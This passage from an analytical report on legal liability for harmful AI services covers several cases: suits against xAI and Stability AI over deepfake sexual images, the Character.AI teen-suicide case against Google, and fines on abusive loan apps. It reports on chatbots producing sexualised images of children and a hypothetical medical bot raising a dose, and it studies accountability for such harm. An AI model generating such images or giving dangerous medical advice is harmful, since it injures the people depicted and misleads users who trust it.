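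Meta and xAI have also sued over misuse of their services. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, in Hong Kong to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram after it had repeatedly got around Meta's ad checks. An order like that binds the named company, so advertisers could avoid it by using fake payer names like those in the KeLing ad network. In July 2026 xAI sued a man for using its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

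These suits show what a determined company can do with its own records and a good law firm, but each company had a particular reason to sue. Storm-2139 stole from Microsoft, CrushAI evaded Meta's rules, and xAI was facing criticism over Grok's images. A developer has no comparable reason to sue over a bot that poses as a paediatrician.

### Google as a supplier of components

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son came closest to settling whether a supplier is legally responsible for someone else's chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

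Google did not run the Character.AI app. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character.AI's founders had developed the underlying technology while working on Google's LaMDA chatbot, and left in 2021 after Google refused to release it. Fortune (2026) reports that Google rehired both men in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence for some of the technology. According to ArcaMax, Google said that Character.AI was a separate company and that Google never "had a role in designing or managing their AI model or technologies".

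In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the claim against Google as a component maker. Under the rule she applied, a component maker can be liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and that made the product defective. Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough to proceed on the second ground. She also accepted that the app could count as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

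At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true, so Conway did not find that Google had done anything wrong. But other suppliers can use her test to assess their own liability. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of strangers through an API can say it had no part in designing Dr Amina. It would find it harder to defend itself if the model tripled a dose without any prompting from the operator, because then the component itself would look defective.

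Under this test, a developer that reviews its customers' apps, advises on their hidden instructions and tests them before launch is taking part in the design, but one that sells a key without checking how it is used is not. Similarly, in the 1990s, Prodigy became easier to sue because it screened its message boards. If courts follow Conway, they will need to distinguish helping to build a product from checking it for danger, or careful developers will face more legal risk than careless ones.

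Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finish the paperwork or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). If the settlement holds, no jury will decide the point in this case. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that the agreements are confidential and covered five cases in four states, and the founders as well as the companies. In late February the settlement was still pending while lawyers argued over fees, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Character.AI stayed open throughout, and neither the settlement amount nor Google's share of it is public.

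### Sued over somebody else's app

A lawsuit filed in California in March 2026 deals more directly with an unregistered app. Police in Tennessee had arrested someone for using a phone app to turn ordinary photographs of teenage girls into sexual images, and they told one victim's family that the app ran on xAI's technology. Three of the girls sued xAI but not the app's operator, which their complaint does not name.

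The plaintiffs' lawyers built their case on how an API works. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) argues that xAI keeps its model on its own servers, so xAI's computers make the image and send it back whichever app a customer uses. On that view, xAI itself produced, held and distributed illegal images, and the app was a "middleman" that let xAI profit while avoiding liability. The complaint adds claims for defective design, negligence and public nuisance, in case the court sees xAI as an ordinary manufacturer.

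The weak point was the link between this app and this model. The lawyers pleaded that the app had bought access from xAI, but only "on information and belief", the usual formula for something a plaintiff suspects but can't yet prove. Their main example of such sales was an API that xAI announced on 28 January 2026, a month after the arrest. xAI may well have sold access in other ways before then, but the example doesn't show that it did.

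In July the lawyers filed a new version of the complaint that added Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, as a defendant. According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), they now say that the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's tools. In the March version, they had said almost the same thing about Grok. The app may have used both models, or the first identification may have been wrong. Either way, even with a police investigation and two law firms working for them, the victims could not be sure for months whose model had made the pictures, whereas the family in Seville would start with only a screenshot.

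The case against Stability AI differs because its models are open-weight and the company never saw the requests. The plaintiffs argue that it was at fault when it released the models. They allege that it trained early versions on data containing abuse images, tightened the safeguards in version 2, and loosened them again when users complained. The law firm Lieff Cabraser wants to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs went through an app built on these models. In a statement to NPR, Stability AI called any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "categorically wrong".

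If only the argument about servers succeeded, developers could escape liability by publishing their models and letting strangers run them. If the argument about release also succeeded, they could no longer do so, at least when the harm was foreseeable and serious. But they would also face claims over modified copies they cannot recall, which would give some of them a strong reason to stop publishing models.

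No court has decided any of this. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that law firms were still asking to lead the litigation in August 2026.

### xAI and its own chatbot

The claims against xAI over Grok itself are simpler because no other operator comes between xAI and the user. Two women joined the same suit in July over images made directly with Grok by men they knew. One alleges that her stepfather generated about 7,000 images from a single childhood photograph. According to the complaint, as reported in CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, xAI sent the authorities one tip containing only the original photograph and did not answer investigators who asked for the generated images and the stepfather's internet address.

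If the allegations are true, xAI had the evidence and knew enough to report him, but left the police to find him by other means. That would seriously weaken the hope that developers' records will help victims. xAI did not respond to CyberScoop.

A California judge refused to pause a separate suit by women over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI's parent SpaceX and related companies under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleged that the companies had removed standard safeguards to win users. The company answered that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways around its protections, and that people who try to make such images should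 face prosecution.

### Two loan-app fines that reached a company

African regulators had less trouble tracing lenders. In August 2021 Nigeria's information technology agency fined Soko Lending, the company behind Sokoloan, 10 million naira (about $24,000) after it sent messages about a borrower's debt to people in his phone contacts. In September 2023 Kenya's data protection commissioner fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, 2.975 million shillings (about $20,000) for using contact details taken from other people to make threatening calls and send threatening messages.

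Both lenders were registered companies in the country where they lent. Soko also had borrowers authorise direct debits, which can be traced to a bank, and it helps a lender to have staff nearby to chase debts. Registration, direct debits and local staff all leave a name on record. The borrowers could also name the app that was threatening them.

Soko was still operating seven months after it was fined, when Nigeria's consumer-protection commission raided its offices. A fine of about $20,000 is small for a lending business with a million downloads, and £50,000 is probably small for a popular nudify site.

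The nudify sites in the San Francisco case were traceable for a similar reason. They charged for images, so somebody had to have an account with a payment company, which a free Telegram bot doesn't need.

### Who has paid so far

| Link in the chain | Case | Cost to the defendant | What happened to the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | San Francisco and Briver | $100,000 and a ban on the owners | Both sites closed |
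| Operator | Ofcom and Itai Tech | Fined £55,000, payment unclear | Blocked in Britain |
| Operator | Nigeria and Soko Lending | Fined 10 million naira | Carried on until later action |
| Operator | Kenya and Mulla Pride | Fined 2.975 million shillings | Unclear |
| Reseller | Microsoft and Storm-2139 | Lost a website, no known payment | Disrupted, according to Microsoft |
| Platform | San Francisco's letters to Apple and Google | No penalty | Stores stayed open |
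| App maker and supplier | Garcia, Character.AI and Google | Confidential settlement | Stayed open |
| Model developers | Tennessee suit against xAI and Stability AI | Undecided | Both companies still trading |

Chiu's most recent step was to send the July 2026 letters in the table, which covered eight apps distributed by Apple and five by Google, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Two years of pursuing websites one at a time evidently persuaded him to turn to the companies that distribute similar products.

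### Why the decided cases mislead

Almost every operator in the table had a registered company, but that doesn't mean most operators do. A case needs a defendant, so operators nobody can trace don't reach court. Counting judgments therefore overstates how often tracing works.

San Francisco's suit is the best available evidence of how often operators can be made to answer, because the city chose its targets by traffic, not by how easy they were to find. Eighteen months later, it had settled with two defendants, expected three others never to appear, and had been unable to serve one. These were the most popular sites of their kind in the world, run for profit and pursued by a large city's lawyers. Suits against small bots would almost certainly achieve less.

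Money also skews which cases are brought. An Orlando firm in the Garcia case has claimed a contingency fee, a share of what the client recovers. Lawyers paid this way need a defendant who can pay, which helps explain why private suits target Google, xAI and Stability AI, while actions against small operators mostly come from public bodies that don't depend on winning money. A rise in suits against developers may therefore reflect which defendants have assets more than who did most of the harm.

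The files leave out many of the easiest cases as well as the hopeless ones. Firms such as Bizo Mobile fix an app when a researcher writes to them, so they never reach a court. Dr Amina's operator is one of the hopeless cases. It has no company and takes no card payments, and the only people it harms are parents who believe they were talking to a doctor.
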